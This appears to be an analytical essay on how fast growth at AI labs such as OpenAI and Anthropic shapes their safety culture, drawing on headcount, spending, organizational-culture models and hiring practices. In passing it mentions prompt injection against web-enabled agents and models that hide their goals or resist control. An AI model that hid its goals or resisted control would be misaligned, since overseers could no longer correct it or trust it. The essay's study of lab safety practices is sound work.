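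Later figures for OpenAI are harder to use, partly because its revenue is in dispute. In September 2026 reporters put its annualized revenue near $70 billion, but Epoch AI now uses $50 billion because the higher number included sales that cloud partners had not shared with OpenAI. Revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), and the quarter was running nearly 20% below the company's projections. Even with 8,000 employees, OpenAI would be earning more per person than in March, but a company missing its projections might well have hired fewer people than it planned.

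The labs need relatively few people partly because much of their spending goes on computing. French-Owen wrote that at OpenAI nearly everything was "a rounding error compared to GPU cost", referring to the chips that train and run the models. Personnel costs were about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company attributes the gap between revenue and headcount partly to staff in research, engineering, sales and operations who direct several AI agents at once. The gap is real, but Anthropic has an interest in explaining it this way because it uses such claims to sell Claude to businesses.

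Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount rose less than sixfold. If headcount had grown as fast as revenue, Anthropic would have had about 81,000 employees, and those who were there at the end of 2024 would have made up at most about 1% of them instead of 18%. Anyone who uses business growth to estimate how much hiring has diluted the staff will therefore greatly overestimate it.

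The way people work can change quickly even when hiring slows. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and staff increasingly use it to run experiments and to automate evaluations and safety audits. A tester who joined in 2024 may now be checking the output of a system that does much of her old work. Revenue per employee is also nearly five times what it was a year earlier, so if her objection delays a release, the company is likely to lose far more money than it would have then.

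## Who the new staff are: research, product, sales and safety functions

A lab's functional mix is how its staff are divided among research, engineering, product, sales, safety and support. If one thousand-person lab employs 700 researchers, and another employs 200 researchers and 500 people who build, sell or support products, staff at the second will probably spend far more time discussing customers. The mix can also change while headcount stays the same, for example when a lab replaces departing researchers with salespeople.

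Research, product, sales and safety staff differ in how far ahead they look, what their managers count as success, and how often their work involves a safety decision. The table is a rough generalization and won't fit every team.

| Function | Usual time horizon | What counts as success | Safety decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Months or years | An idea that still works in a large training run | Rare but far-reaching, such as which abilities to train |
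| Product and engineering | Weeks or months | A launch and the users it brings | Frequent and mostly small, such as what a tool can access by default |
| Sales | A quarter | A signed contract | Occasional, such as a customer's request for an exception to the usage rules |
| Support | Hours or days | A solved problem | Daily, such as noticing that a complaint describes real harm |
| Safety | Hours to years | A finding that changes a decision | Most of the job |

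A new salesperson may care about safety as much as any researcher, but she may go months without making a safety decision or seeing a colleague make one. When one does come up, she is likely to have a customer waiting and a sales quarter about to end. Support staff, by contrast, hear about harm before almost anyone else, but they usually have little say over what the lab releases.

### Operators, engineers and executives

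In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein argued that most organizations contain three occupational subcultures. Operators run the daily work and rely on one another's skill to handle the unforeseen problems they know will always come up. Engineers design the core technology and prefer solutions that don't depend on people, whom they tend to see as a source of mistakes. Executives answer for the company's financial survival. They manage from a distance, largely through numbers, and suspect subordinates of making the information they report look better than it is. Engineers and executives also care what their peers at other companies think, so part of their culture comes from outside the organization.

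All three groups can take safety seriously and still disagree about what it requires. Suppose users find a way to talk a model into giving dangerous help. An engineer will want to retrain the model or add an automatic filter. An operator who reads the abuse reports may want more people reading them, because she has seen users get around filters. An executive will ask how many users have done it and what a week's delay would cost. A lab that hires mainly engineers will tend to add filters, even if nobody decides against having more people read the reports.

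The scheme doesn't fit an AI lab perfectly, because salespeople don't belong clearly to any of the three groups and researchers can belong to two. According to *Reflections on OpenAI*, the head of the Codex project used to tell French-Owen to think of each researcher as a "mini-executive". French-Owen's account does support the idea that people carry occupational habits between companies. Many of OpenAI's engineers came from Meta, and he noticed they had rebuilt a version of TAO, Meta's system for storing data. Engineers may also bring an old employer's sense of when a product is ready to launch, though he did not report that.

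### The mix at OpenAI

The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*, which relays a Financial Times report, is the best available guide to whom OpenAI wanted to hire. The company planned to reach about 8,000 employees, with most of the new hires working in product development, engineering, research and sales. It was also recruiting specialists in "technical ambassadorship" to help companies integrate its tools. The Decoder linked much of the hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside other companies, which requires hands-on work at the customer's site.

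Safety is not on that list. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the list covers only most of the hires and the newspaper may have counted safety researchers under research. But if OpenAI grew from 4,500 to 8,000 people without hiring anyone for safety, the share of its staff working on safety would fall by 44%, even if none of them left. To keep the share constant, 44% of its safety staff at the end of the year would have to be new.

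OpenAI had already changed its structure to suit a larger product business. In May 2025 it announced that Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, would lead a new division called Applications, made up of existing business and operations teams. Altman remained OpenAI's chief executive and said he would concentrate more on research, computing and safety. The change could protect researchers from quarterly targets, since someone else was now responsible for them. It also gave the product staff their own leader, which under Schein's theory makes it easier for them to develop a subculture.

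### What Anthropic's spending shows

Anthropic's prospectus breaks down the company's spending by function. TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives the cost of serving customers and the growth rates.

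The figure for research and development is inferred from a finance newsletter's reading of the filing. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) calculated that counting half of research and development spending as a cost of serving customers would cut Anthropic's gross margin to about 55.5%. The margin was about 85.4% without it, so half of research and development spending must have been about 30% of revenue, or $4.9 billion.

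| First half of 2026 | Spending | Share of operating costs | Compared with first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | About $9.7 billion | 57% | About 5 times |
| Serving customers | $2.4 billion | 14% | 2.3 times |
| Sales, marketing and administration | About $4.9 billion | 29% | 16 times for sales and marketing alone |

Anthropic's spending on sales and marketing grew about three times as much as its spending on research and development. This doesn't show that it has turned from a research lab into a sales organization, because most of the money did not go to employees. Tom's Hardware points out that the sales and marketing figure includes the cut that cloud companies take for reselling Claude. A reader commenting on OnlyCFO estimated that cut at about three-quarters of the total, though the reader's figures don't quite add up. Research and development spending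 is also mostly on computing, which Tom's Hardware estimates at no less than $5.9 billion. If personnel costs were about 15% of revenue in the first half, as they were over the first nine months, the entire staff cost about $2.4 billion, or a seventh of operating costs.

These figures therefore can't show how many salespeople Anthropic employs. They suggest that a lab can sell far more without hiring salespeople at the same rate, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft do much of the selling. The customers still need attention, though. TheWrap reports that more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, or more than two such customers for every employee. The breakdown has no separate line for safety, and Anthropic presumably counts most of it under research and development.

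The mix of Anthropic's staff may also affect who controls the company. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), employees other than the founders receive a special class of shares that can vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects most of the board. If he is right, the trust's power depends partly on the views of employees, most of whom have been there for less than a year and who include salespeople as well as safety researchers.

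### Two accounts of OpenAI

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen compared the company to Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. He described a group of scientists and tinkerers who accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history, after which the company developed ambitions to sell to governments and businesses. He wrote that research, applied (the product teams) and go-to-market (sales and related work) operated on very different time horizons. Some teams sprinted all the time, others watched over long training runs, and others worked at a steady pace.

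He also thought that people's goals and views depended on both their tenure and their part of the company. These effects are hard to separate because research is the oldest part of OpenAI, so long-serving employees are more likely to be researchers. Their tendency to see the company as a research lab or a non-profit may come partly from being researchers. Comparing a researcher and a product manager who were both hired in 2025 would help to distinguish the two effects.

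He describes a Codex launch team of about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two go-to-market staff and a product manager, who built the product in seven weeks. People measured everything in "pro subs", or subscriptions to a paid plan, which surprised him after years in business software. The work included enabling internet access, which exposes an AI agent to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions for it in a web page or document.

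French-Owen wrote that OpenAI's safety staff worked on practical risks, including prompt injection, so specialists elsewhere in the company may well have checked Codex for it. But he listed no safety specialist on the Codex team. He also wrote that teams usually made the decisions about the technical work they planned to do. In a company that works this way, many small safety decisions depend on what a few engineers consider their job.

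Researchers had even more freedom. They chose most of their own problems, and probably nobody would work on something they considered boring or already solved. A researcher might spend a year studying whether a model can hide its goals, but few would volunteer to run the same misuse test on every new release, so a lab needs to employ people specifically for such work. French-Owen's impression that practical risks got more attention than theoretical ones suggests that OpenAI had employed such people, and that researchers' curiosity had not been enough to make loss of control a main focus.

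Simo wrote that research, safety and the mission still came first at OpenAI. At most technology companies, she wrote, product and engineering teams drive innovation, whereas OpenAI's products grow out of research. Her example was Sora, which began as a way to understand physics and became a video app. She said that successful products were steps toward AGI, and that colleagues often debated whether even a widely successful product would distract them from it. She also wrote that OpenAI designed its products to help people achieve their goals and did not optimize for time spent using them.

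The two accounts agree on much, including that ideas came from the bottom up. They could also both be right about how success was measured, since a company can choose not to maximize the time people spend in an app while its launch teams count subscriptions. French-Owen's account is better evidence of how product teams judged success in early 2025, because he was on one and Simo had not yet joined. She may have changed things after she arrived, but her essay is better evidence of the leadership's stated values than of what product teams did.

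Their views on safety are closer than they first appear. Simo said that safety is everyone's job, but she also praised OpenAI's specialist Safety Systems team and the several teams that work on alignment. When safety is everyone's job, each team can assume another one will object. Simo's answer was that every team feels responsible for the safety of its own technology. French-Owen's essay gives no example that shows whether the Codex team did.

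### How many people work on safety

French-Owen wrote that "a large number" of people at OpenAI worked on safety systems. A year earlier, in August 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune that departures had reduced the company's AGI safety staff from about 30 to about 16. OpenAI had roughly 1,000 employees at the time, so the group's share of the staff would have fallen from about 3% to less than 2%.

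Both men could be right, because they counted different people. Kokotajlo meant those who worked on the dangers of future systems that might outperform humans, while French-Owen included those who worked on practical risks such as hate speech. A broad count of safety staff could cover at least four kinds of work: alignment research, which tries to make models pursue what their developers intend; misuse prevention, which tries to stop users from getting harmful help; security, which protects models and systems from theft and intrusion; and policy, which includes writing usage rules.

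The next table gives invented numbers for an imaginary lab that grows from 500 to 5,000 people.

| Type of work | Staff at 500 | Share | Staff at 5,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 25 | 5% | 60 | 1.2% |
| Misuse prevention | 10 | 2% | 180 | 3.6% |
| Security | 10 | 2% | 120 | 2.4% |
| Policy | 5 | 1% | 40 | 0.8% |
| All four | 50 | 10% | 400 | 8% |

Whether the lab's safety work appears to have grown or shrunk depends on the measure. The lab has eight times as many safety staff as before, but the share of its staff doing alignment research has fallen by three-quarters. Safety's share has risen if it includes only misuse prevention and security. The security figure is especially hard to interpret, because some of the lab's security staff would be there even if its models were harmless, just as a bank employs people to keep intruders out.

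### More safety staff, but a smaller share

Whether the imaginary lab's safety culture has weakened depends partly on what its safety staff do. In alignment, as in other research, one good method can help every model the lab trains, however many salespeople it employs. So the number of alignment researchers matters, and 60 should achieve more than 25.

For people who review releases, workload matters more than the number of safety staff or their share of headcount. If the lab made four releases a year when it was small and makes 40 now, it has gone from 12.5 safety staff per release to 10. Headcount may also understate how much there is to check. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The amount of code is a crude measure, and reviewers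 can use AI too, but a lab that hired one reviewer for every ten engineers in 2024 can't assume the same ratio is enough now.

The share of staff who work on safety matters most for their everyday contact with other staff. If the lab picked a team of 17 at random, the size of the Codex team, the chance that it included at least one alignment researcher would be 58% when the lab was small and 19% when it was large. The chance that it included anyone from the four kinds of safety work would fall only from 83% to 76%. Real teams are not random, and managers can assign a safety specialist to each one, but they would have to deliberately arrange contact that used to happen by chance.

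Safety culture consists mostly of what employees outside the safety staff do. Suppose all safety staff would speak up about a worrying result, as would 60% of other employees. In a lab of 500 people, 50 of them safety staff, 320 people (64%) would speak up. If the lab grows to 5,000 people, 400 of them safety staff, and the 60% rate holds, 3,160 people (63%) would speak up, so the smaller share of safety staff makes almost no difference. But if only 30% of the other employees in the larger lab would speak up, the total falls to 36%. Doubling the safety staff to 800 without adding to total headcount would raise it only to 41%.

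Under these assumptions, the large lab could fully make up for its smaller share of safety staff if 61% of other employees were willing to speak up instead of 60%. Safety specialists might raise that percentage by teaching colleagues what to look for, or lower it if engineers start to think that noticing problems is someone else's job. In that case, a lab could hire more safety staff every year and still have a weaker safety culture. It could find out by asking its engineers and salespeople when they last raised a concern.

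## How norms reach newcomers: a model of hiring, learning and turnover

The number of ordinary staff at a lab who would speak up about a worrying result depends on whom the lab hires, what staff learn from managers and colleagues, and who leaves. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of this process. The models can help determine whether fast growth must erode a norm or does so only under certain conditions, but they can't be used to judge how cautious OpenAI's staff are.

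### Harrison and Carroll's simulation

In 1991, J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll published a computer simulation of how organizations pass on their culture. They later applied the approach to growth and decline, mergers and terrorist organizations in *Culture and Demography in Organizations* (2006).

In Harrison and Carroll's model, each simulated employee has an enculturation score, which measures how fully they hold the values management wants. If the value is caution and the scale runs from 0 to 1, a salesperson at 0.9 would accept a delayed release without much argument, while one at 0.2 would be baffled by it.

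In each round, employees leave at a rate the researchers choose. The company then hires enough people to replace them and meet its growth rate. A company of 1,000 that loses 10% of its staff and grows by 10% has to hire 200 people. If it loses 10% and triples in size, it has to hire 2,100.

The company hires from a pool of applicants whose scores vary. Recruiting selectivity is how strongly it favors applicants who already fit. LaPlante's (2006) Stanford article about the book gives personality tests and interviews by several employees as examples of selective recruiting.

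Socialization then changes employees' scores. Managers use training, bonuses and company retreats to pull employees toward the values management wants. Coworkers pull each other toward what the group already believes, so they reinforce a norm when most of them hold it and spread indifference when most don't. Socialization also loses force over time.

Harrison and Carroll found that the culture usually settles at an equilibrium, even with high turnover and rapid growth. Individuals keep arriving and leaving, but the average score stops drifting because managers' influence raises low scores more than high ones. If a wave of hires pulls the average down, the same training raises scores more than it did before, until the gain each year matches the loss. In the book, they called an organization's culture "quite surprisingly, very static".

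However, a steady culture may differ from the founders' culture. The average can settle far below a lab's starting level and stay there for years, and a newcomer who saw only the later period would think nothing had changed.

They also found that culture is stronger in shrinking companies than in growing ones. A shrinking company hires few people, so most of its staff have had years of socialization. A strong culture is therefore not a reliable sign that a company is healthy.

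People who fit badly are also more likely to leave, an effect Harrison and Carroll called alienation. When Carroll spoke to LaPlante about mergers, he named hiring selectivity, socialization by managers and alienation as the strongest influences in the model. He cautioned that the advice to encourage misfits to leave rested on specific assumptions in a theoretical model.

The simulation assumes that employees fit when they match what management wants. This matters a great deal for AI labs because management's priorities can change. If a lab's leaders come to care more about speed, the cautious early employees become the ones who don't fit, and the process that once protected the founding norm starts to remove the people who hold it.

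### A worked example with invented numbers

A much cruder model than Harrison and Carroll's shows how these influences combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any lab.

Let m be the average commitment of the staff to a safety norm, from 0 (none) to 1 (the founders' level). Let s be the share of this year's staff who were already there last year. With 10% attrition, the tenure formula gives an s of 82% if the staff grows by 10% in a year and 30% if it triples.

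People who stayed move a fraction c of the way toward the founding norm each year. With c = 0.2, someone at 0.5 moves to 0.6. Newcomers arrive with commitment h. By the end of their first year, their colleagues' average has a weight of a in their views, the founding norm has a weight of b, and their original view has the rest. (In the tenure formula, a stood for attrition. Here it stands for learning from colleagues.) Next year's average is

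s[(1 − c)m + c] + (1 − s)[(1 − a − b)h + am + b]

With a at 0.5 and b and c both at 0.2, newcomers learn more from colleagues than from leaders, and everyone gets some steady reinforcement. The table shows the value m settles at if nothing else changes.

| Growth per year | Newcomers' starting commitment (h) | Leaders' pull (b and c) | Average commitment settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
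| Tripling | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Tripling | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Tripling | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Any | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the slow-growing lab, newcomers are less than a fifth of the staff and learn from committed colleagues. Their commitment rises from 0.5 to about 0.80 in their first year. Commitment among those who stayed is about 0.91, so the average across the lab is 0.89.

When the lab triples in size every year, newcomers are 70% of the staff. They also learn less in their first year, reaching only 0.72, because most of the colleagues they copy are recent hires too. The average falls to 0.74 but doesn't collapse, because leaders still pull everyone toward the norm.

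Better screening recovers most of that loss. If newcomers arrive at 0.7, the tripling lab settles at 0.85. The same improvement in hiring would lift the slow-growing lab only from 0.89 to 0.94, so selective hiring helps the tripling lab more than twice as much. But selectivity is hardest to maintain during such rapid growth, because the tripling lab has to fill 2,100 posts for every 1,000 people it had, while the slow-growing lab has to fill 200.

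With no pull from leaders, average commitment falls toward the level newcomers bring with them, and growth affects only how fast. Newcomers pick up half of their first-year views from colleagues, but those colleagues pass on only the current average, which each group of hires lowers a little. If the lab starts at 1 and newcomers arrive at 0.5, average commitment after five years is 0.81 if the lab grows 10% a year and 0.56 if it triples every year. A lab that relies on newcomers to absorb its norms from colleagues could therefore believe for several years that the method works.

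The tripling lab probably looks better in the table than it would in practice. The model gives every newcomer the same pull from leaders whether there are 200 of them or 2,100, but founders have only so many hours. If tripling halves their pull, so that b and c fall to 0.1, commitment settles at 0.63. Most of the danger of fast growth in this model lies in such side effects, meaning thinner teaching and hastier hiring, and a lab can do something about both without slowing down. (Onboarding programs and hiring interviews are the obvious places to look.)

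In the model, norms recover more slowly than they decline. When the slow-growing lab starts tripling, it falls halfway from 0.89 to 0.74 in a little over a year. If it returns to 10% growth after settling at 0.74, it takes more than two years to climb halfway back, because it has fewer newcomers to influence in their most impressionable year. A pause in hiring would therefore help more slowly than its advocates might hope.

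### When a strong culture stops learning

These models treat the values that leaders want as the right ones, so more commitment is always better. James March, an organization theorist at Stanford, studied what happens when an organization's shared beliefs can be wrong. His *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) simulates an organization of 50 people and a world with 30 features, each either 1 or −1. Each person begins with random beliefs about these features and no opinion on some of them. The organization also has a "code", the accepted beliefs in its rules, norms and procedures, which begins neutral on every feature.

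In each round, a person who disagrees with the code on some point adopts the code's belief with a fixed probability, which represents the speed of socialization. Meanwhile, the code changes only by shifting toward the majority view among people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. People never observe the world directly and learn only from the code.

In March's model, everyone ends up agreeing, including about things that aren't true. Across 80 runs of each setting, organizations that socialized people slowly ended up knowing more than those that did so quickly, because people who have adopted the code have nothing left to teach it. Organizations did best when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to accept it. A mix of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but fast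 learners got most of the benefit, so March saw no obvious reason for anyone to choose to learn slowly.

He then let people leave at random and replaced them with recruits whose beliefs were random. Recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, and more turnover always lowered the average person's knowledge. But when socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code, because a few recruits happened to be right where everyone else was wrong. When socialization was slow, turnover only did harm. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds several real-world features to the simulation, also finds that a little turnover helps and offsets the problem of strong socialization.

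Turnover helped most in a changing world. March gave each of the 30 features a 2% chance of flipping in every round. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while and then decayed until it was no better than guessing, because everyone had come to agree and the code could no longer adjust to the changes. With 10% turnover per round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

This matters for AI labs because the dangers from AI change with every generation of models. If a lab trained everyone to worry about the risks its founders had in mind in 2021, its staff could end up agreeing with one another but out of date. Someone who has worked on bank fraud for ten years may spot a kind of misuse the founders never considered, and will be more useful before she learns which worries her new colleagues take seriously. March pointed out that replacing leavers with people closer to the code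 would make turnover much less useful as a source of new ideas. Raising h from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore has a drawback that the worked example leaves out.

That drawback is smaller if a lab can select for willingness to act on a danger without also selecting for opinions about which dangers are real. Interviewers may find this hard, since an applicant who names the same dangers as they do will tend to seem more serious.

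March's result also gives little support to tripling a lab's staff, because his simulated organization never grew and the turnover that helped it was moderate. His model also assumed that the organization could identify members whose beliefs were more accurate than its code, but a lab can't easily tell whose fears about an unprecedented disaster are accurate. If it relies on people who have been right about product launches, it will learn mostly about launches.

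### Tipping points

In the worked example, a lab that has lost some of its commitment can recover by hiring more slowly or putting more effort into teaching newcomers. The economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson described conditions in which it might not recover. Their 2017 paper, *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design, and Performance*, models an organization with a leader, senior managers of two types who prefer different projects, and junior managers who later replace the senior ones. In a lab, one type of manager might delay a release when a tester objects, while the other might go ahead.

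The leader can let senior managers decide or make one decision for everybody. Managers know their own divisions better than she does, and junior staff work harder when they expect their boss to believe in the project. A single decision gives her consistency and the project she wants. She therefore delegates only if enough managers share her aims. If hiring or promotion brings in many who don't, she makes the decisions herself again and loses some of the benefit of the managers' knowledge. A founder who starts approving every release in person may be reacting to this, and outsiders could easily mistake it for growing caution throughout the company.

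Junior managers learn from a mentor and, if that fails, from the managers around them. If μ is the share of cautious managers, the share in the next generation is

μ + 2μ(1 − μ)(G − ½)

G is the probability that a junior with a cautious mentor becomes cautious through mentoring. The better off cautious managers are than the others, the higher G is. If neither type is better off, G is ½ and the cautious share doesn't change. If G is 0.6, a share of 60% rises to about 65% in one generation, whereas a share of 95% rises only to about 96%. Change in either direction is slow when nearly everyone is of one type, because there are few people left to convert and few mentors to pull anyone the other way.

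Managers in this model also care how well others of their own type are doing, so belonging to the larger group is more rewarding. If that loyalty is strong enough and circumstances don't clearly favor one type, the share of cautious managers climbs toward 100% when it starts above a threshold and falls toward zero when it starts below it. Two companies with the same technology and market can therefore end up with opposite cultures because one started with a slightly larger share of cautious managers.

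Besley and Persson showed that the culture that takes over an organization can be bad for it, because its spread depends on what managers gain from it rather than directly on the leader's results. Once a culture has taken over, a modest change in circumstances may not dislodge it. They illustrated this with IBM, which still had 62% of the mainframe market in 1980. But its share of the whole computer market had fallen from 60% to 32% in ten years, partly because it missed the rise of minicomputers, and managers had great difficulty shifting its attention away from mainframes.

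With one change, the worked example behaves similarly. Suppose the leaders' pull stops when average commitment drops below 0.8, because the managers who are supposed to pass the norm on no longer believe in it. In a lab that starts at 1 and triples in size every year, average commitment falls to 0.90, then 0.83, then just under 0.80 in the third year. From then on, it falls toward 0.5, and cutting growth to 10% a year only slows the fall. If the lab had grown by 10% a year from the start, commitment would have stayed at 0.89 or above.

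The choice of 0.8 is arbitrary, but whether any such threshold exists makes a large practical difference. If one does, a lab has to make sure its managers hold the norm before it hires the people they will teach, whereas without one it can grow quickly for three years and repair the damage later. All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there, which makes a complete loss of the leaders' pull less likely, though 5,300 people can't all learn directly from them. Besley and Persson's model also assumes that all managers are promoted from within. At a lab that recruits senior managers from other companies, as OpenAI has done, the balance can cross a threshold even if nobody changes their mind.

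### What the models leave out

The worked example reduces culture to one number per person, and Harrison and Carroll's enculturation score does much the same. Real employees can worry a lot about biological weapons and hardly at all about a model that resists control, and French-Owen's description of OpenAI suggests that many do. An average also hides how commitment is spread, since 0.74 could mean that everyone is fairly committed, or that 74% of the staff are completely committed and the rest not at all. In the second case, a tester's objection has about a one-in-four chance of reaching someone who doesn't care. *Dynamics of organizational culture* (2017) gives each simulated person a network of connected beliefs and a drive to keep them consistent, which seems to better capture how someone might accept one safety argument and reject another.

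People in a company also differ in how much influence they have, but the worked example counts a founder and a trainee equally in the average that newcomers copy. Carroll and Harrison (2002), in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, gave each pair of people a separate degree of influence, which changed with how similar the two had become. The network still settled into a stable pattern as people came and went. Unequal influence therefore doesn't by itself undermine the finding that cultures reach an equilibrium, but it could change the level at which they settle, especially if newcomers copy whoever gets promoted. Emery (2014), in *Opinion transmission in organizations*, modeled influence as passing through a network of people who ask one another for advice. In a lab, it would then matter whether a new engineer usually gets advice from a safety researcher or from the person at the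 next desk.

People also learn mostly within their own function. If a lab's research staff grows by 10% a year with new hires starting at 0.7, while its sales staff triples every year with new hires starting at 0.3 and learning only from other salespeople, the worked example gives 0.94 for the researchers and 0.64 for the salespeople. The gap would probably lead to arguments about releases, but the formula doesn't include one group overruling another. In Besley and Persson's model, the leader can overrule her managers, but the two types never fight each other for control.

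Upholding a norm also takes effort, so people may leave it to others. Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2023) modeled culture as a public good, something everyone benefits from whether or not they contribute. The temptation to let others do the work becomes severe in a large organization. They found that people can still keep a culture going because productivity is very sensitive to each person's contribution, though this sensitivity also means that a small shock to the culture can disrupt complex work. Safety norms may not be protected by this sensitivity, because if an engineer stops reporting odd results, her team's productivity will probably go up for a while.

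The models of hiring and learning also leave out customers and rivals. In the worked example, the leaders' pull stays at 0.2 whether a delayed release costs the lab nothing or a hundred million dollars. March modeled competition separately in the same article. Against a single rival, an organization with better average performance is more likely to win, however erratic it is. Variability matters more as the number of rivals grows, and against a great many it matters more than the average. Standard procedures and accumulated knowledge tend to make performance reliable, which helps an organization avoid finishing last but can reduce its chance of finishing first. Careful testing before a release mostly prevents bad outcomes, so in a crowded race to build the best model it may do little for a lab's chances of winning, even if everyone there is committed to testing.

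## Screening for mission in hiring, and who leaves

In the worked example, a lab that tripled every year recovered most of its lost commitment by hiring people who already leaned toward the founders' norm. A real lab can do this only if such people apply, its interviewers recognize them, and they stay once they see what the job is like.

### Who applies, who gets in, who stays

Benjamin Schneider, an organizational psychologist, developed the attraction-selection-attrition theory in the 1980s. Schneider (2020), in *People Management in Work Organizations*, restated its core claim, that an organization is the people it attracts, selects and keeps. People apply to places that seem to suit them, managers pick applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Each step makes the staff more alike. Schneider did not think this was always good. Billsberry (2004), in *Selecting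 for Fit*, noted that Schneider expected such organizations to become ingrown and resistant to change.

In the best-known test of the later steps, *Matching People and Organizations*, Chatman (1991) followed 171 entry-level auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms and compared each recruit's values with the firm's. She measured values by having people sort 54 value statements, such as flexibility, from most to least characteristic. Recruits whose values matched the firm's on arrival adjusted faster, were more satisfied and stayed longer. Recruits who went through the most vigorous socialization also ended up fitting better than the rest. Chatman claimed only "some support" for these patterns. Auditors are a useful comparison for AI labs because a good auditor sometimes has to refuse a paying client, but Chatman didn't measure whether anyone refused.

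Less evidence supports the idea that people sort themselves when they apply. *Do People Make the Place?* examined people choosing between job offers from the same two organizations. Of the needs the researchers measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organization and those who chose the other.

Even so, the pool of applicants can matter more than the interview. The next table uses invented numbers for a lab whose interviewers pass most committed applicants and some of the others.

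| Case | Applicants committed to the norm | Committed applicants who pass | Other applicants who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, little-known lab | 50% | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Famous lab, same interview | 20% | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Famous lab, applicants rehearse | 20% | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Famous lab, stricter interview | 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The lab in the second row has not changed its interview, but its hires are half as likely to be committed because fame and money have attracted more applicants with other motives. A stricter interview recovers part of the loss, but the lab then has to interview one and a half times as many people to fill the same number of posts. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Dario Amodei has questioned whether Anthropic's newer employees are joining for the right reasons. If he is right, the cause may be a change in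 who applies rather than a decline in how well interviewers screen them.

### Anthropic's culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could cost revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests the questions but does not fully script them. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and what they did about it.

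Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held a culture interview "since day one". The question about the stock seems to be newer. Two former employees said it was not part of the process before, and candidates on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, reported being asked it in 2025. The stock became valuable enough to make the question uncomfortable at roughly the same time.

According to Pelaez's *Anthropic Culture Interview*, a coaching firm's guide for applicants, the interview is part of hiring for every role and level of seniority. So even a salesperson who will rarely meet a safety researcher at work has had at least one conversation about safety before joining.

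Anthropic recruiter Nick Lewis told SignalFire that interviewers need training and at least 30 days at the company, according to the blog of MokaHR, a recruitment software vendor. The tenure requirement excludes few people. Even at Anthropic's growth rate in the year to September 2026, about nine in ten employees would have met it on any given day. Preparing interviewers therefore depends mostly on training, and the company has to do a lot of it. Anthropic must have hired roughly 3,700 people that year, including replacements for people who left. If it gave the culture interview to five candidates for each hire, its interviewers would have held more than 70 every working day.

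It is unclear whether the interviewer can veto a candidate, and Axios does not report it. MokaHR implies that Anthropic makes offers conditional on agreement about values and that OpenAI does not do so as explicitly, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for either claim. The veto matters because if the culture interview is one score among six, a brilliant engineer can do badly on it and still get the job.

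OpenAI has tied its mission to pay and promotion. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2020 that its criteria for employee levels included how well people had absorbed the Charter, with junior staff expected to understand it and senior staff to hold others to it. OpenAI was much smaller then, and the criteria may have changed since. Less is publicly known about Google DeepMind. Its parent company long rated candidates on "Googleyness", which included intellectual humility and comfort with ambiguity. These are reasonable qualities to want in a colleague, but a weak guide to how someone would handle a dangerous model.

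### Pay as a filter

Turning down money is harder to fake than an interview answer. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from its rivals, and Sam Altman said that it was offering some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. OpenAI's head of research told colleagues that the company was recalibrating pay. But Dario Amodei said on the Big Technology podcast that Anthropic would not answer such offers person by person, because an employee whose name Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. Axios reports that Anthropic also gives job candidates one offer, which they cannot negotiate.

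Amodei defended the policy on grounds of fairness, but it also works as a filter, because it lets the people most willing to leave for money go. It is less clear what the policy selects for, since anyone who turned Meta down might have believed in Anthropic's mission or expected its shares to do better. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and by late 2026 there was talk of a stock-market listing at $1.5 trillion. On those figures, a holding from March 2025 would have grown about 24-fold, before allowing for newly issued shares. Nobody could count on that in 2025, but an ambitious investor might also have taken the risk of staying.

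Refusing to bid for individuals does little to change who applies, because a lab's ordinary pay can still be high. Some candidates spend thousands of dollars on private coaching and mock interviews. Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells interview practice, told Bloomberg that the cost makes sense if it raises a candidate's pay by $200,000.

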